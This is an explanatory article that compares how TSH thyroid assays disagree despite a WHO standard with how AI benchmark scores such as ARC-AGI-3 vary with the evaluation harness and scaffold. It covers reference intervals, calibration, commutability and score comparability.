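# Thyroid test standardisation as a precedent for comparing AI evaluation scores

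## What do a TSH result and an AI benchmark score report?

Doctors measure thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH, also called thyrotropin), a pituitary hormone, in blood to find out whether a patient's thyroid is underactive or overactive. Laboratories use commercial tests, called assays, from competing manufacturers, and two assays can give different numbers for the same blood. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers have a similar problem with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models, but the score depends on the test's software and settings as well as on the model. Laboratory medicine has worked on the disagreement between TSH assays for many years. Whether its remedies would help with AI scores depends first on what each kind of number measures.

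A patient may have a TSH of 4.0 milli-international units per litre (mIU/L) at one hospital and, soon afterwards, 5.6 at another nearby. The patient's thyroid may have got worse, or the second hospital may use a different machine. Kalaria, Sanders and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnosis and management of subclinical hypothyroidism is assay‐dependent*, ruled out the first explanation by testing the same blood twice. They took samples from 93 patients with subclinical hypothyroidism, meaning a mildly raised TSH with normal thyroid hormone, and re-ran each sample at a second laboratory within 24 hours. One laboratory used Roche assays and the other used Abbott assays. The Roche TSH results were 40% higher on average, and only 41 of the 93 patients had the same diagnosis from both. Of the 53 patients identified with the Roche assays, 40 had normal thyroid function on the Abbott assays. Their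 letter to the BMJ, *Different thyroid assays may greatly affect diagnosis and management of hypothyroidism* (2021), added that nobody yet knew whether one assay leads to overtreatment or the other to missed disease.

Readers of AI news had a similar problem in July 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gave Anthropic's model a score of 30.2% in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported 38.3% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used its own test software and the benchmark's public games, while ARC Prize's verified scores come from a different set of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test, but comparing that with 30.2% is fair only if the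 official software suits both models equally well, which was the point in dispute. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute centred on whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked some features.

### From a failing thyroid to a number in mIU/L

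The pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain, releases TSH into the blood, and TSH stimulates the thyroid to make its hormones, thyroxine (T4) and triiodothyronine (T3). Those hormones in turn reduce the release of TSH. When the thyroid begins to fail, it makes less T4, so the pituitary releases more TSH. A high TSH therefore usually means an underactive thyroid.

TSH responds steeply to changes in thyroid hormone. *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone and Thyroid Hormones (Triiodothyronine and Thyroxine)* (Van Uytfanghe, Ehrenkranz and colleagues, 2023) describes the relation between TSH and free T4 as log-linear. Free T4 (fT4) is the roughly 0.03% of thyroxine in blood that is not bound to proteins. The relation is log TSH ≈ a − b × fT4, where a and b are constants, so equal steps down in fT4 multiply TSH by equal factors. A fall in fT4 too small to look abnormal may already have pushed TSH out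 of its usual range, so doctors normally order TSH first. But if the pituitary has failed, a patient can be short of thyroid hormone without the expected rise in TSH. Even in other patients, TSH may take weeks or months to settle after a sudden change in thyroid hormone.

Laboratories measure TSH with an immunoassay, a test that measures a substance by how much of it binds to antibodies. In the common design, the instrument mixes the patient's serum (the liquid part of clotted blood) with two antibodies that bind to different parts of the TSH molecule. One antibody holds the molecule on a solid surface, and the other carries a label that can give off light. The instrument washes away whatever has not bound, triggers the label and measures the light, which is brighter when the serum contains more TSH.

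To convert the light reading into a concentration, the laboratory also runs calibrators, which are materials with assigned TSH values. The instrument's software fits a curve through the calibrators' signals, finds the patient's signal on that curve and reports the matching value in mIU/L. Each manufacturer chooses its own antibodies and assigns the values of its own calibrators, so two assays can give different results for the same serum. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains an international standard for TSH, whose fourth version dates from October 2023, but the material does not behave like patients' serum in every assay.

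The doctor still has to decide whether 5.6 mIU/L is high. One aid is the reference interval, which usually covers the central 95% of results from a chosen healthy group, so about one healthy person in twenty falls outside it. Lorde, Elgharably and Kalaria (2023), in *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals*, explain that the term replaced talk of "normal" values, partly because people took a normal result to mean an absence of disease. The doctor can also use a decision limit, a fixed value at which a guideline calls for action, whatever the spread of results among healthy people. For subclinical hypothyroidism, guidelines recommend treatment with levothyroxine, a manufactured form of T4, once TSH reaches 10 mIU/L, or earlier if the patient has symptoms.

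A manufacturer can publish a reference interval for its own assay, but the limit of 10 applies to every assay. Given the average difference between the Roche and Abbott assays, a TSH of 7.5 on the Abbott assay would be 10.5 on the Roche assay, and the same patient would move from observation to daily tablets. Kalaria and colleagues found that seven of the 40 patients whom the Abbott assays had placed in the subclinical group had a TSH above 10 on the Roche assay.

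### From a set of tasks to a percentage

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, has used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, to explain how a benchmark run works. The software that runs the benchmark, called the harness, puts each question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. It sends the prompt with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. It then finds the chosen letter in the model's reply and checks it against the answer key. The score is the share of correct answers.

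Even this simple procedure varies. Among the public programs that Epoch AI compared, one sets the temperature to 0 by default, another to 0.5 and a third to 1.0, and they word the request for an answer differently. Scoring rules vary more from benchmark to benchmark. For coding tasks, the harness runs tests on the program that the model wrote. For some question sets, a second AI model marks the answers, and the choice of that model can change the score. On ARC-AGI-3, the percentage measures how efficiently the model acts compared with a human baseline, rather than the share of tasks it completes. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on that benchmark.

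Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs it repeatedly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes how this software works. The scaffold builds a prompt from the task description, the list of tools and the record of what has happened so far. It then classifies the model's output as a final answer, a tool request or a malformed string. It carries out tool requests, handles errors, compresses the record when it grows too long, and stops after some number of steps. Each of these design choices can affect the score, but the published score usually appears with only the model's name. By contrast, *Reference Intervals and Cut-Off Values for Thyroid Tests*, a study of Croatian adults, repeats the recommendation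 that clinical laboratories state the test method on the patient's report.

OpenAI and ARC Prize also use "harness" to mean the scaffold, and the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol was about how the scaffold handles memory. The official version discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages. On the same public games, the same model scored 13.3% with the official version and 38.3% with OpenAI's.

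ARC Prize has since adopted two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with its developer's features. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. Both results are useful, but they can mislead when the harness isn't named. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the 99.9%. ARC Prize promised to label both conditions on its leaderboard, but its summary list, ARC Prize's *Results*, gives a single ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model and names no harness. It lists GPT-5.6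 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%. A reader comparing these figures would attribute the whole 92-point gap to progress between the two models, although GPT-6 Astra's best score on the Standard harness would leave a gap of about 55 points.

### Random error and systematic difference

Repeated measurements of the same thing rarely agree exactly. Clinical chemists call this scatter random error, or imprecision. Averaging reduces it, so the mean of four independent repeats has half the scatter of a single result. A systematic difference, or bias, is a gap between methods that no amount of averaging removes.

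*Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera* reports how TSH results differed between instrument types and between laboratories using the same type. Laboratories measured TSH in control samples chosen to behave like patients' serum. Across 25 samples, the median result was 2.36 mIU/L on Abbott's Architect instruments and 45% higher, at 3.42 mIU/L, on Roche's Cobas instruments. Laboratories using the same instrument type differed far less, typically by about 6% for Abbott and 4% for Roche. Adding a hundred more Abbott laboratories would have made the Abbott figure more certain, but it would have stayed near 2.4 mIU/L.

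A TSH result can be modelled simply as result = (1 + b) × true value + e, where b is the assay's bias and e is random error that changes from run to run. With enough repeats, e averages out. To find b for any one assay, a laboratory would need the true value, but no reference measurement procedure (a method accepted as giving the true value) is in use for TSH. Comparing the Abbott and Roche assays gives only the ratio of their (1 + b) factors, about 1.45, and cannot show which assay is closer to the true value.

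AI scores scatter too, and short benchmarks scatter a great deal. When Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI rightly concluded that the differences were not statistically significant. If the 198 questions count as independent draws, a score of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3 percentage points, and Epoch AI saw variation of the same size without changing anything. Changing the scaffold often has a larger effect. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that entries of the same model differed by a median of 15.6 points with different scaffolds and 5.4 points with the same scaffold. The 5.4 points probably overstate the variation due to chance, because months could pass between entries and the scaffold could change in that time.

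An assay's bias can differ between samples. The simple model assumes it is the same for every sample, which matters for any attempt at a remedy. *The interference of anti-TSH autoantibody on clinical TSH detection* lists results for individual patients whose blood was tested on both an Abbott and a Roche assay. One patient had 4.339 mIU/L on Abbott and 4.620 on Roche, which is 6% higher. Another had 9.787 on Abbott and 7.830 on Roche, which is 20% lower. A third, whose blood contained antibodies against TSH itself, had 6.053 on Abbott and 8.580 on Roche, which is 42% higher. No single conversion factor would make all three pairs agree.

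Models and scaffolds seem to interact in a similar way. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a scaffold that shows the model worked examples tied for best of four scaffolds with Anthropic's Sonnet model but was second worst with its smaller Haiku model, and it tripled the gap between them. This is thin evidence on its own, because the test had only 15 tasks and Sonnet went from 11 successes to 13 in an identical rerun of one configuration. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined several benchmarks and found the same kind of effect on a larger scale. On some of them, changing only the scaffold can substantially change which models appear to perform best.

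### Correspondences to test

Clinical chemists and AI evaluators have written about these problems separately. The table below pairs ideas from the two literatures, and each pairing is a hypothesis that may be wrong. A reference model would be a fixed AI model that evaluators run alongside the models under test, so that they can relate the other scores to its score. Clinical chemists group TSH assays into generations by the lowest concentration the assays can measure reliably, and that limit has so far fallen about tenfold with each generation.

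The comparison between serum and a model seems to fit agents less well, because the line between the sample and the test is clear for blood but depends on the test's purpose for an agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* points out that someone who wants to know how a finished product performs should count the scaffold as part of the thing measured.

| Thyroid testing | AI evaluation | What must hold for the match to be useful |
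|---|---|---|
| Assay | Harness, including any scaffold | A change of harness shifts scores in a regular way that a correction can capture |
| Serum sample | Model | The model stays the same from one test to the next, and evaluators can separate it from its scaffold |
| Calibrator | Reference model | The reference model's score moves between harnesses as other models' scores do |
| Assay generation | Benchmark version | The new version measures the same quantity as the old one, over a wider range |

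## Why do laboratories use different TSH reference ranges?

Laboratories print a reference interval beside each TSH result so that the doctor can compare the patient with healthy people. Each assay has its own interval. These intervals often don't cancel out the differences between assays, though Kalaria and colleagues told the BMJ that people generally believe they do. A TSH of 4.5 mIU/L is high by Roche's published interval, which ends at 4.20, but normal by Abbott's, which ends at 4.94. Yet Roche's assay usually gives the higher reading for the same blood, so one would expect its upper limit to be higher too. The mismatch comes from how manufacturers and laboratories set the intervals.

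### Making an interval from healthy people

The standard procedure, called the direct method, needs at least 120 healthy people. *Reference Intervals and Cut-Off Values for Thyroid Tests*, a study of Croatian adults, used this method. The researchers recruited 357 people at routine medical check-ups. They excluded pregnant women, people on thyroid medication, people whose history suggested thyroid disease, and anyone with raised antibodies against the thyroid, which can appear years before the gland fails. They measured TSH in the remaining 305 people on an assay from the Chinese manufacturer Snibe and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which were 0.77 and 5.04 mIU/L.

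Each limit depends on the results of very few people. In a group of 120, the upper limit is roughly the third-highest result, so one or two people with an undetected thyroid problem can move it. Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues (2017), in *Harmonization of Serum Thyroid-Stimulating Hormone Measurements Paves the Way for the Adoption*, had 14 manufacturers measure blood from the same 120 Americans. The upper limit on the Roche assay was 4.56 mIU/L, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.87 to 6.25. That interval is wider than the spread of the upper limits that the 14 manufacturers publish.

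Reference ranges also depend on whether people with thyroid antibodies are excluded. Beyter, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of thyroid hormones reference intervals based on thyroid antibody levels*, analysed Turkish hospital records with and without these people. On the Roche assay, the upper TSH limit was 4.60 mIU/L for people without antibodies and 6.08 for everyone. About 38% of the Roche group had antibodies, probably because doctors tend to order antibody tests when they already suspect thyroid disease. The effect should be smaller in an ordinary group of healthy volunteers.

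### Making an interval from routine results

Recruiting healthy people is slow and expensive, especially for a laboratory that wants a separate interval for each age group. The indirect method instead uses results the laboratory already has. Płaczkowska, Terpińska and Piwowar (2022), in *Establishing laboratory-specific reference intervals for TSH and fT4*, applied one version to 105,927 TSH results from a university hospital in Wrocław, Poland. A hospital's records include both healthy and ill people, so the method estimates the healthy people's results from the shape of the overall distribution.

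TSH results have a long tail of high values, but in healthy people their logarithms roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The researchers took logarithms, divided the results by age and dropped the extreme values. They then plotted the sorted results against the values that a normal distribution would give at the same ranks. In such a plot, results that follow the bell curve form a straight line, and results from ill patients bend the line at its ends. The researchers fitted the equation ln TSH = c + a × z to the straight middle part, where z is the position on a standard normal distribution and a and c are the slope and intercept of the line. The central 95% of a normal distribution lies between z = −1.96 and z = 1.96, so the limits are

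lower limit = exp(c − 1.96a), upper limit = exp(c + 1.96a).

For adults aged 18 to 39, the method gave a reference range of 0.63 to 4.51 mIU/L, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.50 and an intercept of about 0.52. Siemens, which made the assay, publishes a range of 0.55 to 4.78 mIU/L for all adults.

The researchers chose the straight part of the line partly by eye, which is a weakness. Newer versions of the method use an algorithm instead. Dirks, den Elzen and colleagues (2024), in *Should we depend on reference intervals from manufacturer package inserts?*, applied one of these versions to more than seven million TSH results from 13 Dutch laboratories. To check it, they measured TSH in 125 healthy hospital employees on four manufacturers' assays. For people aged 18 to 60, the indirect upper limits, from the laboratory results, were within 0.2 mIU/L of the direct ones, from the employees,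 on all four assays.

### Borrowing an interval from the leaflet

Many laboratories copy their TSH reference interval from the leaflet that comes with the assay. Bokulić, Zec and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory policies and practices for thyroid function tests in Croatia*, sent a questionnaire to 111 laboratories and received 53 replies. Of those that replied, 91% used the manufacturer's interval for adults. Only 36% verified the intervals they adopted, although the international standard for medical laboratories requires verification. The share that verify may be lower among all Croatian laboratories, since those that skip the check had a reason not to answer.

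The check is easy to pass. Under the usual guideline, a laboratory tests 20 healthy people and accepts the interval if no more than two fall outside it. By the binomial formula, an interval that is too narrow and excludes 10% of healthy people instead of 5% will still pass about 68% of the time. One that is too wide and covers 99% of healthy people will pass almost every time. Dirks and colleagues note that if all 20 results fall inside the interval, it may be too wide. But a correct interval would also produce that outcome in about 36% of checks, so 20 people are too few to tell whether the interval is too wide.

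Thienpont and colleagues list the reference ranges given in the leaflets of the 14 assays. The table shows eight of these ranges, ordered by upper limit. The last column shows the upper limit that each assay produced in the shared group of 120 Americans.

| Manufacturer | Interval in the leaflet (mIU/L) | Share of healthy people covered | People tested | Upper limit in the shared group (mIU/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
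| Fujirebio | 0.31–3.07 | 95% | 140 | 3.67 |
| DiaSorin | 0.30–3.60 | 95% | 519 | 4.30 |
| Roche | 0.27–4.20 | 95% | 516 | 4.56 |
| Snibe | 0.30–4.50 | 95% | Not stated | 3.91 |
| Siemens | 0.55–4.78 | 95% | 229 | 4.23 |
| Abbott | 0.35–4.94 | 99% | 549 | 3.88 |
| bioMérieux | 0.25–5.00 | Not stated | 60 | 4.32 |
| Beckman Coulter | 0.34–5.60 | 95% | 217 | 4.41 |

Across all 14 assays, the correlation between the upper limits in the leaflets and those from the shared group is only about 0.3. This suggests that the leaflet limits don't mainly reflect how each assay reads. For example, Abbott's upper limit is higher than Roche's in the leaflets but lower in the shared group.

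The results from the Dutch employees were similar. Their upper limit was 4.79 mIU/L on Roche's assay, compared with 4.20 in the leaflet, and 3.97 on Abbott's, compared with 4.94. Only the Siemens leaflet closely matched the measured range at both ends. The employee results alone would be weak evidence against the Abbott leaflet, because only 125 people were tested and the confidence interval for the measured limit, 3.82 to 5.71, includes the leaflet's figure. Routine results from three Dutch laboratories with Abbott assays strengthen the case. Their indirect upper limits for people aged 18 to 60 were between 3.94 and 4.32, all well below the leaflet's figure.

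### One blood sample, two verdicts

Suppose that a laboratory using Roche's assay reports a TSH of 4.5 mIU/L. We can estimate what Abbott's assay would have shown by comparing both assays with a consensus value, a statistical estimate from several assays' results on the same serum. For TSH between 0.5 and 5 mIU/L, Thienpont and colleagues found that Roche's assay typically read 3.1% above the consensus and Abbott's 7.0% below it. The same serum would therefore read 4.5 × 0.930 / 1.031, or about 4.1 mIU/L, on Abbott's assay. If both laboratories used the same upper limit and it fell between these two results, only the Roche laboratory would flag the patient as high.

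If the 4.5 had come from the Abbott laboratory, Roche's assay would have given about 5.0, and again only the Roche laboratory would have flagged the patient. This happened to one of the patients tested on both assays in *The interference of anti-TSH autoantibody on clinical TSH detection*, whose TSH was normal by Abbott's leaflet and high by Roche's.

Roche's upper limit would have to be about 11% higher than Abbott's to compensate for the difference between the assays. It is 15% lower, so the intervals add to the disagreement. Dividing each result by its own upper limit, as a doctor might do to make the results comparable, also increases the disagreement. For the serum in the example, the readings differ by 11%, but the ratios are 1.07 at the Roche laboratory and 0.82 at the Abbott laboratory, a difference of 30%.

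### Assay, population and statistical choice

Two reference intervals can differ because of the assay, the people tested or the percentiles used as limits. Every manufacturer tested the same group of Americans, and the researchers calculated the same percentiles for each assay, which comes close to isolating the assay's effect. The upper limits still ranged from 3.01 mIU/L on the assay from LSI Medience, a Japanese company, to 5.14 mIU/L on the assay from Mindray, a Chinese company. Recalibrating the assays to a common target narrowed that range considerably.

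Reference ranges also vary with the population tested. In the Polish data, the upper limit was 4.23 mIU/L for people aged 40 to 64 and 5.20 mIU/L for those aged 90 and over. Researchers still disagree about whether TSH rises with healthy ageing or because older people have more undetected disease. If disease explains the rise, a higher limit for older people would hide that disease. Median TSH also tends to be higher in populations that get too little iodine, according to Van Uytfanghe and colleagues.

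The effect of ethnicity is harder to separate from other causes. Snibe based its interval of 0.30 to 4.50 on Chinese people. The Croatian researchers, who found 0.77 to 5.04 on a Snibe assay, attributed the difference to race and ethnicity. They point out that an earlier study of a neighbouring population found a similar interval, 0.75 to 5.32, on Roche's assay. This suggests the population matters, but diet or the way researchers chose the volunteers could also produce such a difference.

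Reference ranges can differ because they use different percentiles, which is the easiest cause to overlook. The range in Abbott's leaflet covers the central 99% of healthy people, so 0.5% of them lie above its upper limit, compared with 2.5% for a 95% interval. Dirks and colleagues report that Abbott's 95% interval would be 0.47 to 3.67 mIU/L. Using the 99% interval instead raises the upper limit by 1.27 mIU/L for the same assay and the same people.

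It also explains most of the odd result with Roche. If both companies used 95%, Roche's upper limit would be 14% higher than Abbott's, close to the 11% difference between the assays in Thienpont's comparison. It would still fall short of the 40% difference that Kalaria and colleagues later measured in British patients. Laboratories add to the confusion by reporting different coverage for their intervals. In the Croatian survey, 24 laboratories said that their TSH interval covered 95% of healthy people, 13 said 99% and six said 90%.

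### How often the diagnosis changes

Patients who take levothyroxine need regular TSH tests to show whether the dose is right. Kalaria, Sanders and colleagues (2021), in *Biochemical assessment of adequate levothyroxine replacement in primary hypothyroidism*, took 100 such patients whose TSH was within Abbott's reference interval and measured the same samples on Roche's assay within 24 hours. Fourteen were above Roche's upper limit, so their doctors might have raised a dose that looked adequate on Abbott's assay. The researchers also compared a year of routine results, more than 100,000 from each assay, and found that 10.7% were above the upper limit on Roche's assay and 4.2% on Abbott's. These routine results are weaker evidence than the 100 shared samples because they come from different patients.

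Switching to another instrument can change how many of a laboratory's patients appear to have a thyroid disorder, especially subclinical hypothyroidism. Coene, Demir and colleagues (2015) found this in *Subclinical hypothyroidism*, a study of Dutch laboratories that included four such switches. They called subclinical hypothyroidism a condition that the laboratory can induce. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues warn that laboratories may change instruments and reference intervals without telling doctors.

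Changing the reference interval alone can greatly change the number of diagnoses. Dirks and colleagues recounted the diagnoses in the Dutch laboratories that used Abbott's assays, replacing the leaflet's intervals for TSH and free T4 with their own indirect ones. The share of patients classified as having overt hypothyroidism (high TSH with low free T4) rose from 0.8% to 3.3%. Much of the rise probably came from the new free T4 interval, which was considerably narrower than the leaflet's. The recount does not show how many of the newly classified patients were ill.

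Setting reference intervals for each assay can make rates of diagnosis more consistent between assays. *Impacts of new sex- and age-specific TSH and FT4 reference ranges* (Yamada, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026) studied a Japanese hospital that used Siemens assays until 2013 and Abbott assays from 2020. With the old intervals, 6.01% of the women tested on Siemens assays counted as having subclinical hypothyroidism, compared with 1.57% of those tested on Abbott assays. With new intervals for each assay, age group and sex, the figures were 2.22% and 2.03%.

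Much of the agreement that now appears between the two assays follows from the definition of a 95% interval, which puts about 2.5% of healthy people above its upper limit whether an assay's results run high or low. Two assays could each flag 2% of women and still flag different women. No woman in this comparison had both tests, so the data can't show whether that happened here.

A local interval shows a doctor where a patient stands among healthy people tested in the same way, but it does not make results from different laboratories comparable. Thienpont and colleagues consider separate intervals good enough for a doctor who uses a single laboratory and knows about the problem. They are a poor solution for patients who move between hospitals and for electronic records that combine results from several laboratories. Similarly, if an AI developer published the usual spread of scores on its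 own harness, readers could place a new score within that spread but could not compare it with a score from another developer's harness.

### One limit for every assay

Guidelines often use a single threshold instead of the local interval, such as the treatment limit of 10 mIU/L, which Lorde and colleagues single out as a problem. In Thienpont's comparison, for TSH of 5 mIU/L and above, Abbott's assay read 14.0% below the consensus value and Mindray's read 8.3% above it. A patient with a consensus value of 10 mIU/L would get a result of about 8.6 from Abbott's assay and 10.8 from Mindray's. On Abbott's assay, the consensus value would have to reach about 11.6 before the guideline recommended treatment based on TSH alone.

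To use the guideline's limit of 10, a laboratory would have to convert it to its own assay's scale, which requires knowing how its assay compares with the ones the guideline was based on. Improving its local reference interval by testing more healthy people wouldn't help, because the limit is not a percentile of their results.

Free T4 can also affect the decision to treat. Besides the seven patients whose TSH passed 10 only on Roche's assay, Kalaria and colleagues found five who qualified for levothyroxine on Roche's results because their free T4 was below its lower limit. Roche's free T4 assay gave results 16% higher than Abbott's, but its lower limit was 25% higher, so the limit overcorrected for the difference and patients were more likely to be classed as low on Roche's assay.

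Reference ranges also differ for pregnant women. In the first weeks of pregnancy, the placenta releases human chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that weakly stimulates the thyroid, and TSH falls. Guidelines therefore recommend a separate range for each stage of pregnancy, based on data from local pregnant women if possible and on fixed limits otherwise. The American Thyroid Association's 2011 guideline set the upper limit for the first trimester at 2.5 mIU/L, and its 2017 guideline raised the limit for most of that period to 4.0 mIU/L.

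In *Accurate interpretation of thyroid dysfunction during pregnancy* (2022), Turkal, Turan and colleagues compared the fixed limits with intervals from their own hospital in Istanbul, where the upper limit for the first trimester was 3.09. Of 705 women in that trimester, 14.5% had hypothyroidism under the 2011 limit and 8.5% under the hospital's limit. The 8.5% is higher than the share a 95% interval should leave above its upper limit, partly because the researchers removed 35 outlying results before calculating the interval. In weeks 8 to 12, the share with hypothyroidism was 12% under the 2011 limit, 8.0% under an interval specific to those weeks and 2.8% under the 2017 limit.

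All these women had their TSH measured on the same Beckman Coulter assay, so the differences come entirely from the choice of limit. Using different assays would add further differences. If the deviations in Thienpont's comparison also hold in pregnancy, a woman with a consensus value of 2.5 would get a result of about 2.3 on Abbott's assay and 3.0 on Mindray's. Under the 2011 limit, she would be diagnosed only if her laboratory used Mindray's assay.

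## If the WHO has a TSH standard, why do assays still disagree?

WHO has maintained an international standard for TSH for decades, now in its fourth version, and laboratories report TSH in the unit that it defines. Even so, assays have continued to disagree about the same blood. The College of American Pathologists wrote in *2024-B Harmonized Thyroid (ABTH)* (2024) that it still saw biased TSH results across instruments.

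A shared standard defines the unit, but results agree only if the standard behaves in each assay the way patients' serum does.

### Inside the ampoule

The British institute NIBSC supplies the fourth standard, coded 81/615, in small sealed ampoules. According to its instructions for use, *Thyroid-Stimulating Hormone, Human, Pituitary (4th WHO International Standard)* (2023), each ampoule holds the freeze-dried residue of a millilitre of solution. The residue contains 2 micrograms of TSH extract purified from human pituitary glands, 1 milligram of albumin (a blood protein) and 5 milligrams of lactose. Users must dissolve all of it in a measured volume of buffer, a solution that keeps acidity steady, because nobody could reliably weigh out part of 2 micrograms.

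Each ampoule contains 11.7 mIU of TSH. Dissolving one in a litre of buffer would give 11.7 mIU/L, a little above the level at which guidelines recommend treatment.

The third standard, 81/565, contained the same bulk TSH in the same formulation as the second, so the replacement maintained the supply without improving the material. Endotext's *Assay of Thyroid Hormone and Related Substances*, a chapter in an online textbook, reports that TSH methods are now moving to the new standard. That move alone should do little to make assay results agree.

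The figure of 11.7 mIU is set by convention, much as the metre was once defined as the length of a particular metal bar. WHO keeps the unit steady by comparing new materials with old ones. For example, *The effects of common matrices for assay standards* (Gaines-Das, Bristow and Brettschneider, 1991) describes 81/565 as calibrated against the Second International Reference Preparation, an earlier WHO material.

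A microgram of TSH does not always have the same effect in an assay, so a unit of mass would not serve as well as the international unit. *The use of recombinant human thyrotropin* compared TSH made by genetically modified cells with the WHO material on two types of immunoassay, and reported 7.7 international units per milligram of protein on one and 7.1 on the other. The fourth standard works out at about 5.9 units per milligram of extract, though the extract may not be pure TSH. Depending on which figure a laboratory used, a result of 4.0 mIU/L would convert to 0.52, 0.56 or 0.68 micrograms per litre.

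### From the ampoule to the patient

Clinical chemists call a result traceable if a documented series of comparisons connects it to an agreed reference. In *Result harmonization in medical laboratories*, Badrick, Beasley-Green and colleagues (2026) describe the general scheme, which comes from the international standard ISO 17511. It starts by defining the measurand, the exact quantity a test is meant to measure. Ideally, a reference measurement procedure then assigns values to reference materials, which manufacturers use to assign values to their own calibrators.

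TSH has no reference procedure, so its chain starts with the ampoule. A manufacturer dissolves the standard and adds it to a blank matrix, a liquid that contains no TSH, to make a series of known concentrations. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues describe this as the typical way to make calibrators. The manufacturer can use the series to assign a value to its master calibrator, which it then uses to assign values to the calibrators it sells with each batch of tests. A laboratory runs those calibrators on its instrument and reads the patient's result from the curve they produce.

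Badrick and colleagues list inconsistent handling of reference materials among the reasons past attempts at standardisation failed. They add that many current tests are decades old and that manufacturers originally calibrated them to in-house standards because few reference materials existed.

Even if every manufacturer follows the chain perfectly, the results will still disagree unless a given amount of TSH produces the same signal whether it comes from the ampoule or a patient.

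### Agreement on the standard, disagreement on the patient

A reference material is commutable if the results different assays give for it are related in the same way as their results for real patient samples. An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a material is not commutable. Assays A and B use different antibodies and labels, so they give off different amounts of light. Both manufacturers calibrated their assays with the same standard, at a concentration of 10 mIU/L.

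| | Assay A | Assay B |
|---|---|---|
| Light from the standard at 10 mIU/L | 1,000 | 500 |
| Light per mIU/L of standard | 100 | 50 |
| Reading for the standard | 10 mIU/L | 10 mIU/L |
| Light from the patient's serum | 400 | 240 |
| Reading for the patient | 4.0 mIU/L | 4.8 mIU/L |

Both assays give the correct value of 10 for the standard, but B's result for the patient's sample is 20% higher than A's. Rechecking the calibration would therefore not reveal a problem.

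The earlier model of a TSH result, (1 + b) × true value + e, helps to explain this. Let s be the light an assay gives per unit of TSH in the standard, and p the light it gives per unit in the patient's serum. Calibration with the standard divides the light by s, so the assay reports p/s times the patient's true value. The factor 1 + b is therefore p/s, and the bias disappears only if p equals s. Two assays with the same p/s can agree even if both are biased. In the example, B's p/s is 1.2 times A's.

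Calibrating with such a material can even create a disagreement. Suppose both assays read the patient at 4.0 before calibration, but B read the standard at 8.33 instead of 10. B's manufacturer would multiply all its results by 1.2 to bring the standard up to 10, raising B's result for the patient to 4.8.

If assay B gives results 20% higher than assay A for every patient, a calibrator that behaves like serum would remove the difference. It would not remove a gap that varied from patient to patient, as it did for the three patients tested on Abbott and Roche assays.

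### Sugar chains, antibodies and serum

TSH is a family of molecules that share a protein core but carry different sugar chains, and the mix of chains can change with thyroid disease. The WHO standard comes from human pituitary glands collected after death, and pituitary TSH is not identical to the TSH circulating in blood. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues report that neither pituitary nor recombinant TSH exactly matches the TSH of people with hypothyroidism, which carries sialic acid, a type of sugar, on its chains. An antibody that binds near a sugar chain may hold one form of TSH more tightly than another. Since manufacturers choose different antibodies, the mismatch between the standard and patients' TSH could differ from assay to assay.

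The liquid surrounding the TSH may also cause disagreement. Serum contains many other proteins, some of which can interfere with antibodies, whereas the dissolved standard contains little besides TSH, albumin and lactose. Gaines-Das and colleagues tested whether a shared liquid would reduce the disagreement. Nine manufacturers used their own assays to measure TSH in serum from 11 patients, first with their own calibrators and then with WHO's standard 81/565 dissolved in human serum that contained almost no TSH. This serum came from patients with overactive thyroids and from volunteers who had taken T3 for five days to suppress their TSH.

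The shared calibrators made little difference. With calibrators in serum from the patients with overactive thyroids, the spread between manufacturers (the coefficient of variation) fell from 25% to 15% for one sample with normal TSH, but only from 21% to 19% for another and from 38% to 35% for a sample with high TSH. Gaines-Das and colleagues concluded that a common liquid was unlikely to improve agreement substantially. They also found no benefit when the organisers, rather than the manufacturers, diluted the standard, so careless dilution was probably not the main cause either.

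They put more weight on how particular samples react with particular assays, especially at very low TSH. Two samples from patients with overactive thyroids both averaged 0.05 mIU/L, but with the manufacturers' own calibrators the spread was 80% for one and 33% for the other. Modern assays measure such low concentrations better, so the 1991 results are a poor guide to how large this effect is now.

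The liquid can still matter a great deal. In another part of the study, the manufacturers dissolved the standard in serum treated with wheat germ lectin, a plant protein that removes proteins carrying certain sugars, and the spread for the first normal sample rose to 62%. So ordinary serum seems a reasonable liquid for a calibrator, although it doesn't eliminate the disagreement. All the shared calibrators contained the same pituitary TSH, so the study could not show how much of the remaining disagreement came from the hormone itself.

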